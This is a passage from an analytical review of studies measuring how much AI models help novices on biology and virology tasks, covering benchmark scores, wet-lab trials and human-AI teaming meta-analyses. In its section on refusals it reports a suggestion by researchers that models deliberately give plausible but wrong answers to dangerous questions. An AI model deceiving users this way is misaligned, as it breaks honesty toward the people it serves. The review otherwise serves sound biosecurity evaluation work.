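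- the Virology Capabilities Test (60 questions)
- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (40)
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (40)
- LAB-Bench (28), which covers practical research skills such as reading figures and finding faults in protocols

Participants had six hours for each of 20 World Class Biology questions, which can have up to five parts, and four hours for each of 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields and is very hard. The published scores are consistent with two answers per question in each arm on most question sets, and one on Humanity's Last Exam. Ten people would then have given nearly 800 answers.

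The 47 participants with scientific or technical training worked in separate groups on the coding tasks. Three tasks from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) took up to five hours each. The long-form virology task took up to 13 hours. It began with two hours of reading, followed by six parts.

All participants submitted their best guess and a confidence rating every half hour. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. The assisted arm could switch between several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of all messages, and on 37.5% of tasks participants also used Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report by itself.

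These participants were novices in biology, but Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports that some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. They may therefore have got more out of the models than an ordinary beginner would. One participant in the internet-only arm also mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

### The scores

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues state as numbers. A dash means that the text gives no number.

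| Question set | Internet-only | Assisted | Average model alone | Best model alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | – | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | – | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 63.3% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% | 21.1% | – |
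| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | below 53.4% | – | – |

The assisted arm beat the internet-only arm on seven of the eight sets. The uplift was 23 percentage points on the Virology Capabilities Test, 31 on the pathogen test and 61 on the "Fragment" task. The pathogen and molecular biology tests use the same all-or-nothing marking as the virology test. The researchers also counted how many options each answer got wrong, and the assisted arm got fewer wrong at every checkpoint.

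Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The "Fragment" task fits that pattern, but the longest task showed no gain, and both arms scored zero on another five-hour ABC-Bench task.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that assisted novices outperformed experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. That result is less certain than the uplift. With about 120 answers, the margin of error on the novices' 27.7% in virology is about 8 points either way, more than their 5.5-point lead. The 10-point lead on the pathogen test and the 7-point deficit in molecular biology are also within the margins. Because the answers came from only ten people, the true margins are wider than these calculations show.

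The virologists' 22.2% is also almost identical to the 22.1% that SecureBio's 36 virologists averaged on the full test in 2025, so it may come from that earlier work.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The abstract's main result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. With models, the success rate was about three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. On the individual tasks where models helped, the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates differ more. The last two rows of this table treat average marks as if they were success rates.

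| Task | Uplift (points) | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-form virology | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The 5% and 17% also need careful interpretation because they come from a statistical adjustment for "variability". The 5% is lower than every internet-only score in the table. A likely reason is that the standard model for right-or-wrong answers averages log-odds, not percentages. Suppose novices have a 20% chance on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the other half. They would get 10.5% right overall, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 5%. If Zhang and colleagues' model worked this way, the 5% and 17% describe a typical question, and the share of questions people got right was higher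 in both arms.

Other descriptions of the study repeat the multiplier without these qualifications. The study's listing for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, has a longer title but gives the same figure, "4.16× more accurate". *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, rounds it to "roughly 4x more accurate".

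A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, argued that the multiplier sounds impressive only until one sees the 5% and 17%, because "absolute competence remains low". The post is right that a ratio should be read alongside its base rate, but it treats these adjusted figures as ordinary scores and overlooks how hard the questions are. The assisted novices got most answers wrong, but their score of 28% is not a sign of low competence on a test where virologists get 22%.

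### Where the models beat their users

The shortfall is clearest in molecular biology, where assisted novices scored 25.3% and the model alone scored 49.2%, a gap of 24 points. A novice who had pasted in every question and copied the best model's reply would have almost doubled their score and beaten the experts by 17 points. On LAB-Bench, assisted novices scored 21 points below the model alone. Both gaps are much larger than the margins of error on the novices' scores.

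OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. If the 60 questions in this study were typical of the full set, the assisted novices scored about 16 points lower than o3 did alone.

The researchers present the 49.2% and 63.3% as examples of the best model's lead. Picking the best model after seeing the results favors the model-alone arm, because the top score partly reflects luck. If six equally able models each had a 40% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, the highest score among them would average about 50%. Real models tend to answer the same questions correctly, which reduces the effect. Luck could therefore explain some of the 24 points, but probably not all of them.

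Participants also could not know in advance which model would do best on a given set. The average model is the fairer comparison for someone who picks a model at random and copies its answers, and the results of that comparison are less consistent. An appendix lists long-form virology as one of only two sets on which the assisted arm beat the average model. The scores in the table show three such sets, though the lead on the pathogen test was only 0.2 points. Another passage reports a mean of 27.0% for the assisted arm across the four sets with expert baselines and describes it as ahead of every other group, including the models. That is hard to reconcile with the average model outscoring the assisted arm on nearly every set. The evidence that the assisted arm did worse than the models is therefore strong for the best model but mixed for the average one.

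The other differences between the arms mostly favoured the people. They could search the web, compare models and request a Deep Research report, while the models usually had a single bare prompt. The people still scored lower than the best model on most sets.

### Where people did better

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which the assisted arm scored 27.8%, the best model 21.1%, and the average model 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks.

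Eighteen answers are too few to support that reading. A score of 27.8% corresponds to 5 correct answers out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 53%. A model with a true success rate of 21.1% would get five or more right about a third of the time.

Some participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online. People in either arm could have done this, so it may not have affected the uplift. But the comparison with the models is unfair if people could look up a question, and perhaps its answer, while the models had to answer from a single prompt. Even without leaked questions, web search and Deep Research may explain the people's lead. Running Deep Research on the 18 questions without a person guiding it would have shown how much of that lead came from the tool.

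The idea that open-ended tasks let people improve on a model also fits the other results poorly. World Class Biology asks for short answers to multi-part questions, and participants had even more time for each one. If the idea were right, they should have had an advantage there too, but Zhang and colleagues report none.

On long-form virology, the assisted arm scored 53.4% and the internet-only arm scored 58.2%, both higher than the average model's score. Since people beat the average model without help from AI, the assisted arm's result is not evidence that people and models do better together.

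Scoring refusals as zero could account for the models' low average on this task. The effect of marking the models on three extra criteria in one part is unknown, because it depends on how they scored on those criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict comparison would require grading the models on the same seven criteria as the people.

Giving participants the key paper may have mattered less to this comparison, because the models consistently found and cited the right literature in their ten attempts at each part. It is more useful for explaining why the models gave novices no uplift. Scale Labs and the study itself suggest that once everyone had the paper, the task became reading it rather than finding it. Neither arm did consistently better. They tied on the first part, the assisted arm did significantly better on the fourth, and the internet-only arm did better on the second,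 third and fifth.

*Novice Uplift?* objects that long-form virology was the only task that really tested dual-use skills, those useful for both legitimate and harmful work, and that its results were the noisiest. The first claim is too strong, because the virology and pathogen questions also test knowledge that could be misused. But the long-form task was the closest thing in the study to a whole project, and it provided the least evidence about uplift or shortfall.

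### How the novices used the models

After each task, participants wrote a short reflection. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label these notes, and the labels give some idea of why people fell short of the models. In the assisted arm, the notes mention these activities:

| Activity mentioned in the notes | Share |
|---|---|
| Using a model to look up facts or methods | 93.5% |
| Trying to verify a model's output | 83.1% |
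| Asking a model for a direct answer | 80.5% |
| Asking for an explanation | 76.6% |
| Doubt about which model's answer to trust | 51.9% |

These percentages can't be shares of participants, although Zhang and colleagues describe them that way. The study had 57 participants, and no share of a group of 57 or fewer rounds to 83.1%. The assisted arm's percentages all match fractions of 77 (83.1% is 64 of 77), and the internet-only arm's match fractions of 68. The unit may be one person's work on one question set, in which case the ten people who answered all the written questions would each be counted several times.

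Read loosely, the figures suggest that novices usually did ask the models for the answer. If so, much of the shortfall arose afterwards, when they changed a good reply or chose the wrong one of several. One participant described getting conflicting replies on a virology question, where Claude approved a substitution in the procedure and Gemini warned against it. The participant consulted outside sources to decide. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models scored better, and suggest that the others trusted the models too little.

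This is plausible, since copying a source that is right more often than you are will raise your score. But participants chose when to defer, so the difficulty of the questions may explain part of the pattern. When a question is easy for the models, they tend to agree with each other, and the user is both more willing to accept the answer and more likely to be right.

Checking may have helped overall by turning more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. The researchers could test this by counting the changes in each direction between the half-hourly guesses. The average scores give some evidence that persistence helped. The assisted arm improved over time on World Class Biology, the pathogen test and the "Fragment" task, while the internet-only arm hardly changed. On long-form virology, however, the assisted arm's scores fell slightly.

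Participants were poor judges of when they were right. When they reported 100% confidence, they were correct about 45% of the time in the assisted arm and about 35% of the time in the internet-only arm. Participants with models gave ratings near 100% much more often. A novice who relies on their own confidence to decide when to overrule a model will therefore often overrule it wrongly and often accept a bad answer without checking.

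The study offers a more specific explanation of the uplift, that models helped mainly by getting people to correct major errors. It estimates that such corrections appeared in 37 percentage points more responses with models, though the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. The same analysis estimates that models made people feel overwhelmed in 40 points more responses, but the raw shares point the other way, with 10% of the assisted notes and 21% of the internet-only notes mentioning it. The raw shares have different units, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using them to compare the arms. Still, a reversal that large is a reason not to rely heavily on the adjusted effects.

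### Refusals

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the same notes that safeguards hardly hindered anyone. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information, and *From Protocol to Pipette* repeats that nearly 90% "reported no difficulty". But the researchers counted the participants whose notes didn't mention trouble with safeguards, which was 69 of 77. The questions that guided the notes asked about unhelpful or frustrating moments but never mentioned refusals, so this is weaker evidence than 69 people saying they had no trouble.

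The conclusion may still be right. When tested alone, two models refused nearly everything on the long-form virology task, yet people using models seldom complained of refusals. Refusals may therefore lower a model-alone score much more than the score of a person using the model, and a low score from a model that refuses is poor evidence that its users would fail.

Zhang and colleagues and Scale Labs both suggest that giving plausible but wrong answers to dangerous questions might deter people better than refusing, because users who are refused know to try elsewhere. The study did not test this by giving participants deliberately wrong answers, and its data are mixed on whether users would catch them. Most of the notes mention checking, and a second model could expose the first one's false answer. But people who were completely confident were wrong more than half the time, so many would probably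 have missed it.

### Designs that someone else carries out

All of these tasks were done on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* considered the results alongside those of a laboratory trial from the same month, in which models did not significantly help novices complete a full workflow. It concluded that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. This interpretation is reasonable, but the studies differed in their participants and scoring as well as in whether the work was physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report on the laboratory trial, raises the possibility that question sets overestimate how useful models are to untrained people.

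The commentary also proposed testing a case that neither study covered, in which a novice uses AI to design a protocol and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The outcome would then depend much less on the novice's manual skill and much more on the quality of the written design.

The best models often outscored the novices using them, which the commentary does not mention. This matters for its proposed experiment because a novice who only has to hand over a document can submit the model's text unchanged, which makes the model-alone score a more realistic guide to the outcome. The experiment would therefore need a third group of protocols, written by the model alone, for the same staff to carry out without knowing who or what wrote them.

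## Laboratory trials with novices, 2025 to 2026

A chat model cannot do physical work, so a wet-lab trial has no direct model-alone arm, and the model's scores on written questions have to substitute for one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from wet labs. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A chat model can attempt the first three by itself.

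### Ten employees at Los Alamos

In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published a pilot study from Los Alamos, the American government laboratory that had been developing a wet-lab test with OpenAI. OpenAI provided technical advice and access to its o1 model. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common exercise in biology. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1 with its "deep research" mode.

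| Result | Internet-only | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Same, with the protein confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Same, with the protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap in its favour of three against one or wider would still occur about 26% of the time.

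The published text is inconsistent about the second attempts. It reports one additional success in the internet-only arm, which would make two of five, but gives the total as "three of five (60%)". The participants' individual results, used for the table above, show that three of the five did pass all three days. One of those three then failed the final check for the protein, as did one person in the assisted arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detecting the protein, so the better summary is two of five in the internet-only arm and three of five in the assisted arm. The assisted arm was ahead by one person on either count.

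When participants got stuck, a specialist might also help them write another prompt, and those who reached an impasse received brief guidance before trying again. In the second-attempt results, therefore, both arms had a specialist and the internet, and one also had o1. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues cautioned against treating the internet-only success rate as a true baseline. They also thought the task too easy to reveal much uplift. Gupta and colleagues class the pilot as an underpowered trend in the model's favour, and a trial with five people per arm could show little more than that.

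The researchers found two problems by watching people work. In earlier sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants said its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. A written test would probably miss both, since graders do not have the equipment in front of them and may reward a thorough answer.

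Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed using such observations to build a better model-alone test. Researchers would run one large trial, find the specific points where a model helped or misled people, and then present those situations to new models as text, images and sound. Scores on this test would relate more closely to laboratory work than scores on existing question sets, but they still would not measure whether a novice could act on the advice.

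### Eight weeks with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One of the two senior authors was Luca Righetti, who criticized OpenAI's o1-preview tests.

Participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only arm and 77 to the assisted arm, whose members could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous exchanges. Everyone received four hours of training in using language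 models before learning their assignment.

The five tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and did not form a single working project. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main outcome was success in all three "core" tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus.

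Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which arm. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and shuffled them, so the staff who assessed them could not tell which came from participants with models. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, which participants could not have reached with the material supplied. They did this before they knew which arm would benefit.

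Four people in the assisted arm (5.2%) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The "planned" columns give the success rates the researchers assumed when choosing the size of the trial.

| Task | Internet-only, planned | Internet-only, actual | Assisted, planned | Assisted, actual | Actual uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes) | – | 78% | – | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
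| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | – | 7% | – | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Models helped most with cell culture and least with cloning, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy, so a chatbot seemed less likely to help with it.

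Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with model access succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). This is the strongest single result for the models, but it calls for some caution because excluding people who dropped out can unbalance randomly assigned groups. The test was also one-sided, and the researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 study would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

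Active Site explained the low completion rate by saying that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. That is true only if success in one task is unrelated to success in another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but even allowing for that rule, only one or two people in the internet-only arm should have finished everything if success were otherwise unrelated, and five did. A few able people evidently did well on all the tasks, and the main result depended on how many of them happened to be in each arm. Two more successes in the assisted arm would have put it ahead.

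### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis after seeing the results. They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, so that estimates for tasks with few successes also drew on data from the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

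For the core tasks as a set, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher than the raw ratio because it draws on tasks in which the assisted arm did better. With a baseline of 6.6%, 8.7% of assisted novices would finish at a ratio of 1.32, and 15.5% at a ratio of 2.35.

Hong and colleagues also divided every task except micropipetting into steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the assisted arm. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, apparently because it divided the tasks differently. In both versions, the only exception is the last step of molecular cloning. The researchers also estimated, for each task, how much more likely assisted participants were to reach a later step.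 The probability that assistance helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

The count of 21 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the whole task. Some steps also required little skill, since participants self-reported that they had started, and requests for the wrong materials still counted. The preregistered milestones were harder to reach, and their results were more mixed. The assisted arm did better on three of the four, including RNA quantification (18.2% against 9.2%), and almost the same on virus production (13.0% against 13.2%). None of the four differences was statistically significant.

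Models did seem to save time. On average over the trial, assisted participants succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than unassisted participants, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Over more than eight weeks, an earlier start and faster progress might lead to more completed projects, but the trial was too short to show this.

### How participants used the models

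People in the assisted arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website, but people in both arms most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

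Hong and colleagues did not score written attempts at the tasks by the models themselves, which would have been the closest equivalent to a model-alone arm. They read the chat logs, and the quality of the models' advice appeared to vary by task. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Assisted participants submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. These requests are an indirect measure of the quality of the advice, because they also depend on what participants asked and which answers they believed.

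Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better. A one-standard-deviation increase in the amount of text exchanged with the models was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success in cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But the interval is wide enough to include a strong relationship, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

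### The AI Security Institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer to testing models and novices on the same task, though only for the written part. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without specialist training wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Participants with access to models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) as those with only the internet. AISI did not give the success rates behind this odds ratio, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%.

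AISI also had models write protocols by themselves. Automated graders scored these from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning the protocol lacked something essential. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory work later confirmed that selected ones could be carried out. This check tested the models' advice separately from novices' manual skill. But AISI published the models' results as scores and the novices' as an odds ratio, and did not say whether models and novices had the same task and marking scheme, so it is unknown how far the novices fell short of the models.

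For physical work, AISI reported only that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no internet-only result for comparison, so these findings do not measure uplift. The link between use and success differs from Active Site's finding, but neither organisation randomly assigned how much participants used a model, and diligent participants may both ask more questions and do better work.

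All of these laboratory results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Reflection, the developer of Beam, was in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models when it published the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In its completed trial of written plans, participants had five hours and could use only their assigned model, which was shown under an alias. The trial had no internet-only arm, so it could not measure uplift over a search engine.

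### Experts in the laboratory

Critics say novice trials study the wrong people. Someone with partial training already has some manual skill and can ask precise questions and spot a bad answer, so a better model might help that person long before it helps a beginner. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognize the risk late. Past attackers have also included trained scientists, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

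Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would attempt such an attack, a country of 300 million would have 300 of them, while a group of 200,000 trained biologists would have an expected 0.2. This calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and leaves out the much greater chance that a trained attacker would succeed. A stronger reply is that some company thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1, explicitly concern people with basic technical backgrounds, so a trial with experts would not test whether a model meets them.

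The evidence that experts gain first is also mixed. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, but the experts used a version of the model that did not refuse. In the hacking trials by Meta and RAND, novices gained more than experienced participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers a way to reconcile the two positions by arguing that well-resourced groups may gain less relative to what they can already do, but that even a modest gain could matter more because they have the staff and equipment to use it. It therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

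An expert trial would need a different design because experts' experience varies widely, from a newly qualified biologist to a professor with 20 years in the field. Each expert could do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, with half of them starting with the model. This would compare people with themselves and, unlike Meta's hacking study, balance out the effect of practice. Active Site has suggested extending its own method to people such as PhD students.

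Other objections concern realism. Active Site barred participants from posting questions online, sending messages or studying at home, restrictions that a real attacker would not face. But it also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. These conditions applied to both arms, so they do not bias the comparison, but they make it hard to say what the same novices could do outside the trial.

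### Three readings of the null result

Active Site's result may mean that written benchmarks overstate how useful models are in a laboratory. The evidence is strongest for molecular cloning. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on Cloning Scenarios, on which several models had already matched or beaten experts. Yet in the trial, models gave participants wrong sequences, and the assisted arm did no better at cloning. AISI found a similar weakness when it tested models alone. With search and software tools, they could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to put a complete design together in the right order. For cloning, at least, the models probably lacked the ability, rather than the novices failing to use it.

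Hong and colleagues also argue that experts write benchmark questions in technical language that a novice would not use. AISI tried to avoid this by writing questions that include photographs and imitate what a beginner in a laboratory would ask. Models first outscored experts on these questions in mid-2025, while the trial was running. Poorly worded questions from novices may therefore matter less than Hong and colleagues suggest, though a real novice must still notice the problem and photograph the right thing.

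Many participants may not have done so, which supports a second explanation, that people used capable models poorly. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the assisted arm never uploaded an image. That figure covers only OpenAI and Google models, because the researchers could not retrieve uploads to Claude, which generated about a quarter of the text. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (units of text, typically shorter than a word). Four hours of general training may not have taught participants what to show a model or when to ask.

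Under the third reading, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They used an exact test, which is stricter than the usual approximation, and a rough calculation suggests that this test had only about a 25% chance of detecting a doubling.

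Low power can explain why the main result was not significant, but not why there was no very large effect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with similar models scored more than five times as high on virology questions as novices with the internet alone. An effect of that size on laboratory tasks would be well above the pooled interval's upper limit of 2.62. The most likely explanation is that the models helped modestly, with the benefit limited by bad advice in cloning and perhaps by poor use of the models in other tasks, and that the trial was too small to confirm it.

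Active Site's chat logs could help separate the last two causes. Trained technicians could follow the instructions that models gave to participants who failed. If the technicians succeeded, the novices had carried out the instructions badly. If they did not, experienced users could ask the same models about the same problems, and the technicians could test the new answers. If those answers worked, that would suggest the novices had prompted poorly, and if they failed, that would suggest the models were the problem.

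## Why people with a model can score below the model

People with a model may score below the model alone because they leave necessary information out of their prompts, fail to recognise a correct answer, override it, or write it down badly. Unequal test conditions may also explain the gap. The clearest evidence on these explanations comes from medicine, where researchers have tested people with a model, people without one, and the model alone on the same cases.

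Researchers can use saved conversations to tell most of these explanations apart. If the right answer never appeared in the conversation, the user asked badly or the model replied badly. If it appeared but the user submitted something else, the mistake came after the answer appeared. In that case, a guess recorded before the user saw any advice can show whether they stuck to their own view or had none and chose wrongly.

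### How common the shortfall is

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper calls an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation", which is the same as uplift. A stricter standard, "human–AI synergy", requires the combination to beat whichever of the two does better alone.

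People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). Both figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI did better alone. The combination scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better, and 0.46 above the person when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the combination scored 69%. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, and the combination scored 90%.

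Simple arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the user turns into wrong ones, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects. Then

$$\text{shortfall} = m\,r - (1-m)\,c$$

Suppose a novice who would score 20% without help uses a model that scores 60% alone, and replaces the model's answer with their own on a random 37.5% of questions. The novice changes 30% of the model's right answers to wrong ones, which loses 18 points, and corrects 7.5% of its wrong answers, which gains 3. They therefore score 15 points below the model. If the model scores 80% and the novice replaces its answers at the same rate, the shortfall grows to 22.5 points, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The novice avoids a shortfall only if the model scores 20% or less.

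Random overruling can't explain the bird result, though, because it would put the combined score between 73% and 81%. Those participants must have had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, so novices working with a model much stronger than they are may judge this poorly.

Results also varied by type of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something (0.19), but this estimate rests on 34 results and its interval includes zero.

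Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss also disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, their update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the loss persists. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20, but it remains significant.

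AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The finding of a loss is also based on just 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest didn't test the AI alone. Studies outside misuse research evidently often leave out a model-alone arm too.

### Leaving out what the model needs

The best evidence on where information gets lost comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2025 preprint by Bean, Payne and colleagues that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose a level of care on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name possible conditions. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of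 the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers later gave the full scenarios to the models directly.

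The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each point.

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Mentioned in a conversation with a participant | Named in the participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, models mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants about 26 points less often than they identified one alone. Participants then named a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. Participants with models also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. That implies a control score of up to 48%, and a negative uplift of roughly 13 points.

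Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

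The models also contributed to the lower scores. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Bean and colleagues also describe two people who reported nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, which advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, so it also shows how much one missing detail can matter.

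### Recognising the right answer

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. This fits the view that people who know less than the model cannot tell which of its replies to keep. Some participants instead judged replies by how the model sounded, and one thought that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

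The way a model presents its answer can affect how much it helps people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of model advice for doctors diagnosing radiology cases and found that the format had a large effect. Compared with doctors who had no advice, those who saw the model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. The list may have helped so little because it leaves the hardest part of the task to the user.

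Choosing between answers is a plausible cause of the shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found in biology. About half of the notes from their assisted arm mention doubt about which model to trust.

### Overriding good advice

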